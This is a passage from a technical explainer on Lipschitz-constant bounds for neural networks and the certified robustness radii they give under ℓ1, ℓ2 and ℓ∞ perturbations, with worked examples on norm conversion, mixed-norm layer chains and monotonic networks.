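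In ℓ∞, no input step attains the product bound of 4. The second layer doubles the ℓ∞ size of a hidden change only when its two entries are equal, so an input step of size 1 would have to change the hidden vector by (2, 2) or (−2, −2). But a step $(h_1, h_2)$ changes the two weighted sums by $h_1+h_2$ and $h_1-h_2$, whose absolute values always add up to $2\max(|h_1|, |h_2|)$. For a step of size 1 this total is 2, so if one sum changes by 2, the other cannot change. The row-sum norms measure how much each neuron can change separately, and so do not account for the fact that the two cannot both change by 2 in the same step.

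## Matching the norm to the perturbations a guarantee must cover

A robustness guarantee covers a stated set of input changes, called the threat model, which is usually an ℓp ball around the input. A Lipschitz bound in the same ℓp norm, combined with the classifier's scores, gives a radius within which the predicted class cannot change.

### The certified radius

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let c be the predicted class at input x, and let i be any rival. The prediction survives a perturbation δ as long as the score gap $g_i(x) = f_c(x) - f_i(x)$ stays positive for every rival. If $L_i$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $g_i$, with inputs measured in ℓp, then

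$$g_i(x+\delta) \ge g_i(x) - L_i\,\|\delta\|_p.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $\|\delta\|_p < g_i(x)/L_i$. The smallest of these ratios is the certified radius:

$$r_p(x) = \min_{i \ne c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_i(x)}{L_i}.$$

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues derive the formula this way for any p in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023). A class ranked below the runner-up can determine the radius. For example, if the scores are 5, 4 and 3, the gaps to the top score are 1 and 2. If these gaps have Lipschitz bounds 1 and 4, the ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the third-placed class determines the radius.

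Sometimes we know only a Lipschitz constant L for the whole score vector, with inputs and outputs both in ℓp. If the scores change by a vector e, the gap changes by $e_c - e_i$. By the duality argument for linear functions, this is at most $\|e\|_p$ times the dual norm of (1, −1), which gives

$$L_i \le 2^{\,1-1/p}\, L.$$

Multiplying the Lipschitz constant of the logit vector by a factor gives a Lipschitz constant for the gap between any two logits. The factor is 1 when the logits are measured in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) and *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) use the same factor in their certificates. Bounding each gap separately often gives a smaller constant. Tobler and colleagues do this by subtracting two rows of the last weight matrix and taking the norm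 of the difference.

A large gap does not by itself guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour images. An ordinary ResNet-56 classifier had a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.07 closed it. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

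The derivation needs $L_i$ to hold only near x, so a local bound is enough. However, a bound that is valid only within distance R cannot certify a radius larger than R. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed local ℓ2 bounds for a handwritten-digit classifier, and the mean certified radius was 6.14 times the one from a simple global bound of 236.

If two classes tie for first place, the gap is zero and so is the radius. Tobler and colleagues found that the certifier by Leino and colleagues wrongly certified any input with all scores equal, at every radius. A certificate also does not show whether the prediction is correct, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius.

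### What each norm describes

An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lets every input coordinate change by up to ε at the same time. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice of ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) consider ℓ∞ especially relevant for images because people do not notice a small change to every pixel.

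A bound on the ℓ2 norm limits the sum of the squared changes, which for a signal is its energy. An attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. On a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 bound of 1 allows an attacker to change one value across its full range or all of them by 4.6/255.

An ℓ1 bound limits the total absolute change and suits attacks that make large changes to few inputs. If values lie between 0 and 1, rewriting any t of them is a perturbation of ℓ1 size at most t. A certified ℓ1 radius above t therefore covers every such attack, along with many others. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (2025) finds the smallest convex set that contains all attacks on t values. This set is the part of the allowed input range that lies in a modified ℓ1 ball, where each change counts as a fraction of the largest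 change possible in that direction.

The same perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another:

| Change to a 32×32 colour image | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| All 12 values in a 2×2 patch, by the full range | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| One value by the full range | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The norms have similar meanings outside images. Behaviour cloning, for example, trains a controller to imitate recordings of an expert. The controller then acts on sensor readings that contain measurement errors. If each sensor is accurate to within a known tolerance, ℓ∞ is the natural choice, because all the errors can reach their limits at the same time. If the tolerances differ, multiplying column j of the first weight matrix by the tolerance of sensor j turns the threat model into the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.

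In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) bound the Lipschitz constant of a neural network controller by the product of its layers' row-sum norms. If the product is L, a sensor error of ℓ∞ size ε changes each of the controller's outputs by at most Lε. Their certificate limits the loss of reward, because a controller has no predicted class to preserve. They prove that if the rewards and the behaviour of the environment are also Lipschitz, then for small ε the worst loss of long-run reward is at most a constant times Lε. To bound the ℓ2 size of the change in a controller's m outputs, they multiply L by m, although √m is enough.

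Wu and colleagues state their bound for sensor errors measured in any ℓp norm, even though they compute only row sums. This works because a vector's ℓ∞ norm never exceeds its ℓp norm.

### Converting a bound from one norm to another

For a vector v with d entries, the three norms satisfy

$$\|v\|_\infty \le \|v\|_2 \le \|v\|_1, \qquad \|v\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty, \qquad \|v\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|v\|_2.$$

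The second inequality holds because the squared length is a sum of d terms, each at most $\|v\|_\infty^2$. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the absolute values of v's entries and a vector of ones.

Now let g be a score gap with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant $L_2$. For any two inputs,

$$|g(x)-g(y)| \le L_2\,\|x-y\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,L_2\,\|x-y\|_\infty,$$

so $L_\infty \le \sqrt d\,L_2$. Replacing the second step with $\|x-y\|_2 \le \|x-y\|_1$ gives $L_1 \le L_2$. The reverse conversions are $L_2 \le L_\infty$ and $L_2 \le \sqrt d\,L_1$, and all four fit into one chain:

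$$L_1 \le L_2 \le L_\infty \le \sqrt d\,L_2 \le d\,L_1.$$

No factor in the chain can be improved. The function $x_1$ has Lipschitz constant 1 in all three norms, which makes the first two inequalities equalities. The sum of all d coordinates has constants 1, √d and d, which turns the last two into equalities. For wide networks with random weights, the results of Dirksen and colleagues imply that $L_\infty$ is √d times $L_2$, up to a constant factor.

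It is best to convert between norms once, for the whole network, because converting at every layer could multiply the bound by a new factor per layer.

A certified ℓ2 radius r also guarantees radius r in ℓ1, but only r/√d in ℓ∞, where d is the input dimension. A certified ℓ∞ radius r guarantees radius r in both ℓ1 and ℓ2.

For a 32×32 colour image, d = 3072 and √d ≈ 55.4. Papers on ℓ2 certificates commonly test the four radii in the table below, as *LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025) does.

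| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 | 1.30/255 |
| 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| 255/255 | 4.60/255 |

Even the largest of these is well below 8/255 in ℓ∞, which would require an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. The smallest, 0.65/255, is less than one brightness step, so if the image uses ordinary 8-bit values, it covers only the original image. The ℓ2 guarantee it was converted from still covers a one-step change to any 1,296 of the 3,072 values, since such a change has an ℓ2 norm of √1296/255 = 36/255.

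The loss grows with image resolution. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the factor is 388, and an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.09/255.

### When the matching norm gives the worse bound

Despite these losses, computing the product bound in the norm of the threat model does not always give the tightest result. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2), the row-sum product is 4, twice the true ℓ∞ constant. The spectral product is 2, which is exact in ℓ2, and converting it to ℓ∞ gives a tighter bound of 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

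To see the effect on a certificate, suppose f is the score of one class and the only other class has a constant score of 1. At the input (2, 0), f equals 4, so the gap between the two scores is 3.

| Source of the ℓ∞ bound | Lipschitz bound | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Row-sum product | 4 | 0.75 |
| Spectral product times √2 | 2.83 | 1.06 |
| Column-sum product times 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| True constant | 2 | 1.5 |

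The radius of 1.5 is the exact distance to the decision boundary, because f falls to 1 at (0.5, 0).

For other networks, the direct bound is tighter. Consider the network ReLU(x1) with a second input that does not affect its output. Its row-sum product is 1, which is exact, while its converted spectral bound is √2. With 3,071 such unused inputs, the converted bound would be 55.4.

We don't have to decide in advance which bound will be better. Each one is a proven upper bound, so the smallest is too. If $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_\infty$ are the three product bounds for a score gap, then

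$$L_\infty \le \min\left(P_\infty,\ \sqrt d\,P_2,\ d\,P_1\right).$$

The same reasoning gives $L_2 \le \min(P_2, P_\infty, \sqrt d\,P_1)$ and $L_1 \le \min(P_1, P_2, P_\infty)$. The smallest term can differ between rival classes, so the bound for each gap can use a different term.

*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) applies the same idea to certificates for p below 1, where the ℓp formula no longer defines a norm but still measures how concentrated a change is. For its baseline, the paper converts an ℓ1 radius r to an ℓp radius in two ways. One gives r, and the other, which uses the fact that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, gives $r^{1/p}$. The baseline keeps the larger radius, which is $r^{1/p}$ only when r is above 1.

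### What happens under the wrong norm

In 2020, Liang and Huang tested how a network built for ℓ2 performs under an ℓ∞ attack. The network was a CIFAR-10 classifier published by Li and colleagues. Its convolutions are orthogonal and so have spectral norm 1. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reduced its accuracy from 72.2% on clean images to 8.4% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The best networks at the time kept 59.5% accuracy under the same attack.

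They present this as a reason to doubt that controlling layer norms makes networks robust. The result is weak evidence for that, because the attack mostly uses perturbations the network was not built to resist. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 1.74, about twelve times the usual test radius of 36/255. The low score is compatible with all of the network's ℓ2 certificates, but it does show that such a network gives very little protection against ℓ∞ attacks of this size.

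The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks against one norm and certified them against three. Their methods track the possible outputs over a whole ball of inputs instead of using a Lipschitz constant.

| Training norm | Clean accuracy | Certified, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, ℓ1 1.0 |
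|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| ℓ2 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% |

Converting between the norms explains the low figures. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.031, a sixteenth of the 0.5 tested. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, less than a third of the radius tested. A certified accuracy of zero means that the method could not rule out a successful attack on any image, but an attack might still fail on some of them.

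### Guarantees in several norms at once

A system may face both small changes across the whole input and large changes to a few values. If a classifier has both an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ certificate for the same input, the two together give a stronger guarantee for ℓp norms with 1 < p < ∞ than either gives alone.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, worked out how much more. Suppose we know that the prediction is constant on an ℓ1 ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon_\infty$, neither of which contains the other. A perturbation outside both must have an entry larger than $\varepsilon_\infty$ and a total absolute change larger than $\varepsilon_1$. The ℓ2 length is smallest when one entry sits at $\varepsilon_\infty$ and the others share the remaining change equally. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is therefore

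$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}.$$

For CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon_1 = 12$ and $\varepsilon_\infty = 8/255$, this is about 0.22, barely better than the 12/55.4 ≈ 0.217 from converting the ℓ1 radius alone.

A linear classifier does much better. Its decision boundary is flat, so if the boundary misses both balls, it also misses their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points in the two balls. Croce and Hein calculated the largest ℓp ball that fits inside the hull. For ℓ2, its radius is almost exactly $\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$, which does not depend on d and is about 0.61 for the same two radii.

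A ReLU network is linear only within each region of its input space, so their proof for networks applies only as far as the region around x extends. Lipschitz bounds remove this restriction. Let $r_1$ and $r_\infty$ be radii certified with global Lipschitz bounds $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ for a gap g. Any δ in the hull has the form $\lambda u + (1-\lambda)w$, with $\|u\|_1 \le r_1$, $\|w\|_\infty \le r_\infty$ and λ between 0 and 1. Moving first by $\lambda u$ and then by $(1-\lambda)w$ lowers the gap by at most

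$$\lambda L_1 r_1 + (1-\lambda) L_\infty r_\infty \le \lambda\, g(x) + (1-\lambda)\, g(x) = g(x).$$

The gap therefore stays positive everywhere inside the hull, however many linear regions the hull crosses. A certificate from a method that examines only the two balls does not extend to the rest of the hull.

The same fact gives another bound on the ℓ2 constant. For any gradient a, the sum of the $a_i^2$ is at most the largest $|a_i|$ times the sum of the $|a_i|$. The largest entry is at most $L_1$ and the sum is at most $L_\infty$, so

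$$L_2 \le \sqrt{L_1 L_\infty}.$$

For other values of p, the corresponding bound is $L_p \le L_1^{1/p} L_\infty^{1-1/p}$. This extends the interpolation bound for a single matrix to a whole network and gives another candidate when choosing the smallest bound. In the small example, the two products 2 and 4 give √8 ≈ 2.83 for p = 2, so the direct ℓ2 product of 2 is tighter.

To obtain useful radii in both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, Croce and Hein added a training penalty that pushes the decision boundary and the edges of the linear region away from each training image in both distances. They tested CIFAR-10 networks against the union of an ℓ1 ball of radius 2, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Their network was provably correct on 35.4% of the test images, while none of the other training methods they compared exceeded 2%. But its clean error was 47%, compared with 23% for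 ordinary training.

Croce and Hein (2021) later conjectured, in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, that the convex-hull argument holds approximately for neural networks even without certificates. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network, already trained against ℓ∞ attacks, for three passes through the data using only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks of size 12 rose from 7.7% to 48.7%, while accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, which the fine-tuning never used, rose from 59.8% to 68.1%. This result fits the conjecture, because a radius of 0.5 lies between the 0.22 guaranteed by the two balls and the 0.61 guaranteed by their hull. However, these accuracies were measured by running attacks, so they do not certify robustness.

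Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together. This raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against all three threat models in the table above at once from 3.5% to 29.3%. Clean accuracy dropped from 51.8% to 40.2%, and certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 from 36.3% to 30.2%.

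## Changing the norm between layers

The product bounds so far measure every layer in the same norm, but we can measure each hidden layer in any ℓp norm. The threat model determines the norm for the input, and the decision that depends on the output determines the norm for the output. For the small network f(x) = ReLU(x1+x2) + ReLU(x1−x2), measuring the hidden layer in ℓ1 instead of ℓ∞ lowers the bound for ℓ∞ perturbations from 4 to 2, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

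### The general chain

Take a network with K weight matrices. Let $p_0$ be the norm for the input, $p_K$ the norm for the output, and $p_1, \dots, p_{K-1}$ any choice of norms for the hidden layers. Then

$$L_{p_0\to p_K}(f) \le \|W_K\|_{p_{K-1}\to p_K} \cdots \|W_2\|_{p_1\to p_2}\,\|W_1\|_{p_0\to p_1}.$$

To prove this, write $h_k(x)$ for the output of layer k, with $h_0(x) = x$. As in the ordinary product bound, the biases cancel and the activations cannot increase a difference in any ℓp norm. For two inputs x and y, this gives

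$$\|h_k(x)-h_k(y)\|_{p_k} \le \|W_k(h_{k-1}(x)-h_{k-1}(y))\|_{p_k} \le \|W_k\|_{p_{k-1}\to p_k}\,\|h_{k-1}(x)-h_{k-1}(y)\|_{p_{k-1}}.$$

The right-hand side contains the same kind of difference one layer earlier, measured in the output norm of the previous layer's factor. Applying the inequality K times gives the bound.

The proof fails if neighbouring factors use different norms for the hidden layer between them. In the small network, the largest absolute entry of each weight matrix is 1, which is both the 1→∞ norm of the first layer and the 1→1 norm of the last. The product of these norms is 1, which is not a valid bound because the true constant is 2. The first factor bounds the hidden change in ℓ∞, but the last requires a bound in ℓ1.

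*On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2026) describes the missing factor as the operator norm of the identity map between the two norms. In a layer of n neurons, the factor for going from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 is n, which here restores the correct bound of 2. The factor for going from ℓ1 to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ is 1, because those norms are never larger than the ℓ1 norm.

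The table gives the bound for the small network under each choice of input norm and hidden norm. In each product, the first number is the norm of the first layer.

| Input norm | Hidden layer in ℓ1 | Hidden layer in ℓ2 | Hidden layer in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 · 1 = 2 | √2 · √2 = 2 | 1 · 2 = 2 |
| ℓ2 | 2 · 1 = 2 | √2 · √2 = 2 | √2 · 2 ≈ 2.83 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 · 1 = 2 | 2 · √2 ≈ 2.83 | 2 · 2 = 4 |

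The ℓ1 norm works well on the hidden layer here because it sums the absolute changes in the two neurons, and that sum is at most 2 when the input changes by 1 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Using the ℓ1 norm for the hidden layer can also make the bound worse. Suppose two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), and the output uses only the first. If the inputs are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, using ℓ1 for the hidden layer gives a bound of 2 because it includes changes in the unused neuron. Using ℓ∞ for the hidden layer gives 1, which is exact.

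### Which mixed norms are easy to compute

Two families of mixed norms have simple formulas, which Xu and colleagues also use. If the output is measured in ℓ∞, we can treat each row separately. By the duality argument for linear functions, a row r can change its output by at most its dual norm, so

$$\|W\|_{p\to\infty} = \max_r \|W_{r,:}\|_{p^*}.$$

If the input is measured in ℓ1, the maximum occurs at a corner of the ℓ1 ball, and each corner picks out one column:

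$$\|W\|_{1\to q} = \max_c \|W_{:,c}\|_q.$$

Together with the spectral norm, these formulas cover six of the nine combinations of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

| | Output in ℓ1 | Output in ℓ2 | Output in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input in ℓ1** | largest column sum | longest column | largest absolute entry |
| **Input in ℓ2** | NP-hard | largest singular value | longest row |
| **Input in ℓ∞** | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest row sum |

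The sums are of absolute values and the lengths are Euclidean. Computing the spectral norm requires an iterative method, while each of the other five norms can be computed in a single pass over the weights.

The table is symmetric because of a duality that Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) state in *Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding*:

$$\|W\|_{p\to q} = \max_{\|x\|_p\le1,\ \|y\|_{q^*}\le1} y^\top W x = \|W^\top\|_{q^*\to p^*}.$$

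The 2→1 norm of a matrix is therefore the ∞→2 norm of its transpose, and the two are equally hard to compute. In earlier work, the same researchers proved that approximating either norm within any factor below √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 is NP-hard. Steinberg had shown in 2005 how to approximate both within √(π/2) in polynomial time, so this is the best possible factor. For the ∞→1 norm, the hardness threshold is π/2 ≈ 1.57.

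Outside these nine combinations, the problem can be much harder. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (2018) shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm within any constant factor when 2 < p < q < ∞ or 1 < p < q < 2.

In all six easy cases, the output's p is at least as large as the input's, so a chain built only from easy factors can move from ℓ1 to ℓ2 and from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, but never back. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the only such chain is the ordinary row-sum product. For ℓ2 perturbations and a single output, we can stay in ℓ2 for any number of layers and then switch to ℓ∞, which gives K different chains for K weight matrices.

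Switching norms between layers can tighten the bound a lot when a layer contains many copies of the same signal. Suppose the first layer copies one input to 100 neurons, and the output equals one of them. The spectral product is 10 · 1 = 10, because a unit change in the input produces a hidden change with ℓ2 norm 10. Measuring the hidden layer in ℓ∞ gives a product of 1, the exact Lipschitz constant. But if the 100 neurons carry 100 separate inputs and the output is their sum divided by 10, the spectral product of 1 is exact, and switching the hidden layer to ℓ∞ raises the bound to 10.

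Switching to ℓ∞ also helps before a max-pooling layer with overlapping windows, which can contribute a factor of 2 in ℓ2 but only 1 in ℓ∞. We then use row sums for the later layers, unless we leave ℓ∞ using one of the hard-to-compute norms.

To use the hard norms, we can replace them with simple upper bounds. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, these include

$$\|W\|_{\infty\to2} \le \sqrt n\,\|W\|_2, \qquad \|W\|_{2\to1} \le \sqrt m\,\|W\|_2, \qquad \|W\|_{\infty\to1} \le \sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|.$$

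With three norms to choose from, a network with 50 weight matrices has $3^{49}$ possible chains. We can find the smallest product without trying them all by going through the layers in order and keeping, for each of the three norms, the smallest product so far that ends in that norm. Each new layer requires at most nine multiplications. The result is never larger than the smallest of the three converted products from the previous section, because all three are among the chains considered.

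### Approximating the ∞→1 norm

The ∞→1 norm is the hard norm that made the small example exact. Its maximum occurs at corners of the two ℓ∞ balls, so

$$\|W\|_{\infty\to1} = \max_{x_j,\,y_i \in \{-1,1\}} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,y_i x_j.$$

For a given x, the best $y_i$ is the sign of $(Wx)_i$, so it is enough to try every x. Opposite vectors give the same value, which leaves $2^{n-1}$ cases for n inputs. The first layer of the small network, [[1, 1], [1, −1]], has two cases. It maps (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2), which both have ℓ1 norm 2, so its ∞→1 norm is 2. With 784 inputs, trying every case is impossible.

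The sum of the absolute entries is in general only an upper bound on the ∞→1 norm, although *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (Latorre, Rolland and colleagues, 2020) gives it as the norm itself. The two are equal when some choice of signs makes every term in the formula nonnegative, which is always possible for a single row. For [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the sum is 4 and the norm is 2.

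A better upper bound comes from semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation. The idea is to replace each sign with a unit vector, and each product of signs with an inner product:

$$S(W) = \max_{\|u_i\|_2=\|v_j\|_2=1} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle.$$

The signs +1 and −1 are unit vectors in one dimension, so S(W) is never smaller than the ∞→1 norm. Grothendieck's inequality limits how much larger it can be:

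$$\|W\|_{\infty\to1} \le S(W) \le K_G\,\|W\|_{\infty\to1}.$$

The Grothendieck constant $K_G$ is the smallest number for which this holds for matrices of every size. Its exact value is unknown. Krivine proved in 1977 that it is at most 1.7823, and Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026) proved in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant* that it lies between 1.773 and 1.7799. The semidefinite bound is therefore at most 78% too large, whatever the size of the layer.

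A numerical solver may stop slightly below the true maximum S(W), so its answer is not automatically a safe bound. The dual problem avoids this. Choose numbers $a_i$ and $b_j$ such that the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{diag}(a) & -W \\ -W^\top & \mathrm{diag}(b) \end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalues. Multiplying it on both sides by the sign vector (y, x) gives $\sum_i a_i + \sum_j b_j - 2y^\top Wx \ge 0$, and so

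$$\|W\|_{\infty\to1} \le \tfrac12\Big(\sum_i a_i + \sum_j b_j\Big).$$

Every valid choice of the $a_i$ and $b_j$ gives a proven upper bound, even if it isn't the best one. Setting all the $a_i$ to $\sqrt{n/m}\,\|W\|_2$ and all the $b_j$ to $\sqrt{m/n}\,\|W\|_2$ gives $\sqrt{mn}\,\|W\|_2$, the same bound as converting from the spectral norm. The semidefinite program searches for a better choice.

For the small network, the converted bound is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. No other choice does better, because the unit vectors $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (0,1)$, $u_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ achieve this value. The semidefinite chain therefore gives 2.83 for the whole network, compared with 2 from trying every case and 4 from row sums. The same matrix appears in quantum physics, where 2 and 2√2 are the classical and quantum limits in the best-known version of Bell's inequality. *The Grothendieck Constant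 is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) notes that $K_G$ describes the largest possible gap for a class of such inequalities.

The solution also gives a lower bound on the norm, because we can round its unit vectors back to signs. We draw a random Gaussian vector g and replace each $u_i$ and $v_j$ with the sign of its inner product with g. The expected product of two such signs is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\langle u_i, v_j\rangle$. In the example, each of the four terms has expected value 1/2, so the expected total is 2. No choice of signs gives a total above 2, so a random draw gives the exact norm with probability 1.

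### Subtracting class rows in the last layer

In a classifier, the chain should end in the gap between two scores. Let $w_c$ be the row of the last weight matrix that computes the score of the predicted class c, and $w_i$ the row for a rival i. If h is the last hidden layer, the gap is $(w_c - w_i)\cdot h$ plus a constant. With h measured in ℓq, the last factor is the dual norm of the difference between the rows:

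$$L_i \le \|w_c - w_i\|_{q^*}\;\|W_{K-1}\|_{p_{K-2}\to q}\cdots\|W_1\|_{p_0\to p_1}.$$

For q = 2, Tobler and colleagues verified this bound in Dafny, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the last factor. For q = ∞, the last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows' weights, and for q = 1 it is the largest of those differences.

Weights that the two classes share cancel when one class's row is subtracted from the other's. For example, if the rows are (3, 1) and (3, 0), the last layer has row-sum norm 4. Bounding each score separately in ℓ∞ gives a factor of 2 · 4 = 8 for the gap. The difference between the rows is (0, 1), so the correct factor for the gap is 1. Subtracting the rows never gives a larger factor than the general method, which multiplies the norm of the last layer by $2^{1-1/q}$.

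This takes little extra computation, because the product over the earlier layers is the same for every pair of classes and we compute it only once. Each pair then requires the norm of one vector, so ten classes require 45 norms. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs, but certifying a single prediction uses only the 999 that involve the predicted class.

The factor is easy to get wrong when the scores are bounded separately. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) states that a network with ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant K is robust to perturbations of size ε if the gap exceeds Kε/2. But one score can fall by Kε while another rises by Kε, so in general the gap must exceed 2Kε. For a network that returns its two inputs unchanged, K is 1 and the gap at (1, 0) is 1. The paper's condition would certify any radius below 2, although changing each input by slightly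 more than 0.5 can reverse the order of the scores.

### One chain for every ℓp threat model

The same paper by Anil and colleagues contains a useful mixed chain. The first layer goes from ℓp to ℓ∞, and every later layer stays in ℓ∞:

$$L_{p\to\infty}(f) \le \Big(\max_r \|(W_1)_{r,:}\|_{p^*}\Big)\,\|W_2\|_\infty \cdots \|W_K\|_\infty.$$

All the factors are exact layer norms, and for any p we can compute them in one pass over the weights. This is useful when p is not 1, 2 or ∞, because then even a single layer's p→p norm is NP-hard to approximate closely. To change the threat model, we only need to recompute the first factor.

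*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau, 2021) uses this chain for ℓ2 inputs. A network is 1-Lipschitz if each row of its first matrix has Euclidean length at most 1 and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix sum to at most 1. Both papers use GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the neurons within small groups. GroupSort is 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm, so the proof of the chain still applies. With this activation, networks that meet these conditions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region.

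For an ℓ2 threat model, the previous section also allowed the row-sum product as a bound, since $L_2 \le L_\infty$. The new chain is never worse, because the Euclidean length of a row is at most its absolute sum. It can be much better. Suppose every row of the first layer averages the 784 pixels of a 28×28 image, with signs that vary from row to row. Each weight has absolute value 1/784, so the first factor depends on the input norm as follows:

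| Input norm | First-layer factor |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1/28 |
| ℓ1 | 1/784 |

For the same score gap, the certified ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii are 28 and 784 times the certified ℓ∞ radius, respectively. Converting the ℓ∞ radius into ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii would have given the same number in all three norms.

The chain doesn't always beat the spectral product. For the small network with ℓ2 inputs it gives 2.83, while the spectral product gives 2.

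These constraints are also simple to enforce during training. A p→∞ norm is at most 1 exactly when each row's dual norm is at most 1, so we can divide any row whose dual norm exceeds 1 by that norm and leave the others unchanged. This satisfies the constraint in one step, apart from rounding. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (2022) warns that many implementations enforce norm or orthogonality constraints only approximately, while a guarantee needs them to hold exactly.

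### Monotonic networks

Some applications need an output that never falls when a particular input rises. A lender, for example, might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. One method of guaranteeing this first bounds each partial derivative of a network g.

By the dual-norm formula, the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute partial derivative of g anywhere. If this constant is at most λ, then adding λ times an input makes the output nondecreasing in that input:

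$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i\in S} x_i.$$

For every input i in the set S, the partial derivative of f lies between 0 and 2λ. Increasing any of the other inputs can raise or lower the output.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams built networks of this kind in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) and *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023). The chain with p = 1 gives the limit λ, which is the largest absolute entry of the first matrix times the row-sum norms of the later ones. The column-sum product can also serve as λ, since it bounds the same constant.

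For the column-sum version, the 2021 paper notes that scaling each column separately is enough, without dividing the whole matrix by its norm, because the norm is the largest of the column sums. The 2023 paper reports that this tends to give better training results, but the 2021 paper notes that it would not work for convolutional networks.

In the small network, the partial derivative with respect to x2 can be −1, 0 or 1, so the output sometimes falls as x2 rises. The chain gives λ = 1 · 2 = 2, and adding 2x2 makes the output nondecreasing in x2, although adding x2 would have been enough. A loose bound therefore preserves the guarantee but adds a stronger upward trend than necessary, which the network g must learn to offset.

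### Averaged norms and network width

The factors in a chain can depend on the number of neurons even when the network computes the same function. If we replace each hidden neuron of the small network with k identical copies and divide the outgoing weights by k, the output stays the same. But the spectral norm of the first layer grows to √(2k), and that of the last layer shrinks to √(2/k). This makes it hard to compare layers across networks of different widths.

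Xu and colleagues use norms that average over the entries instead of summing:

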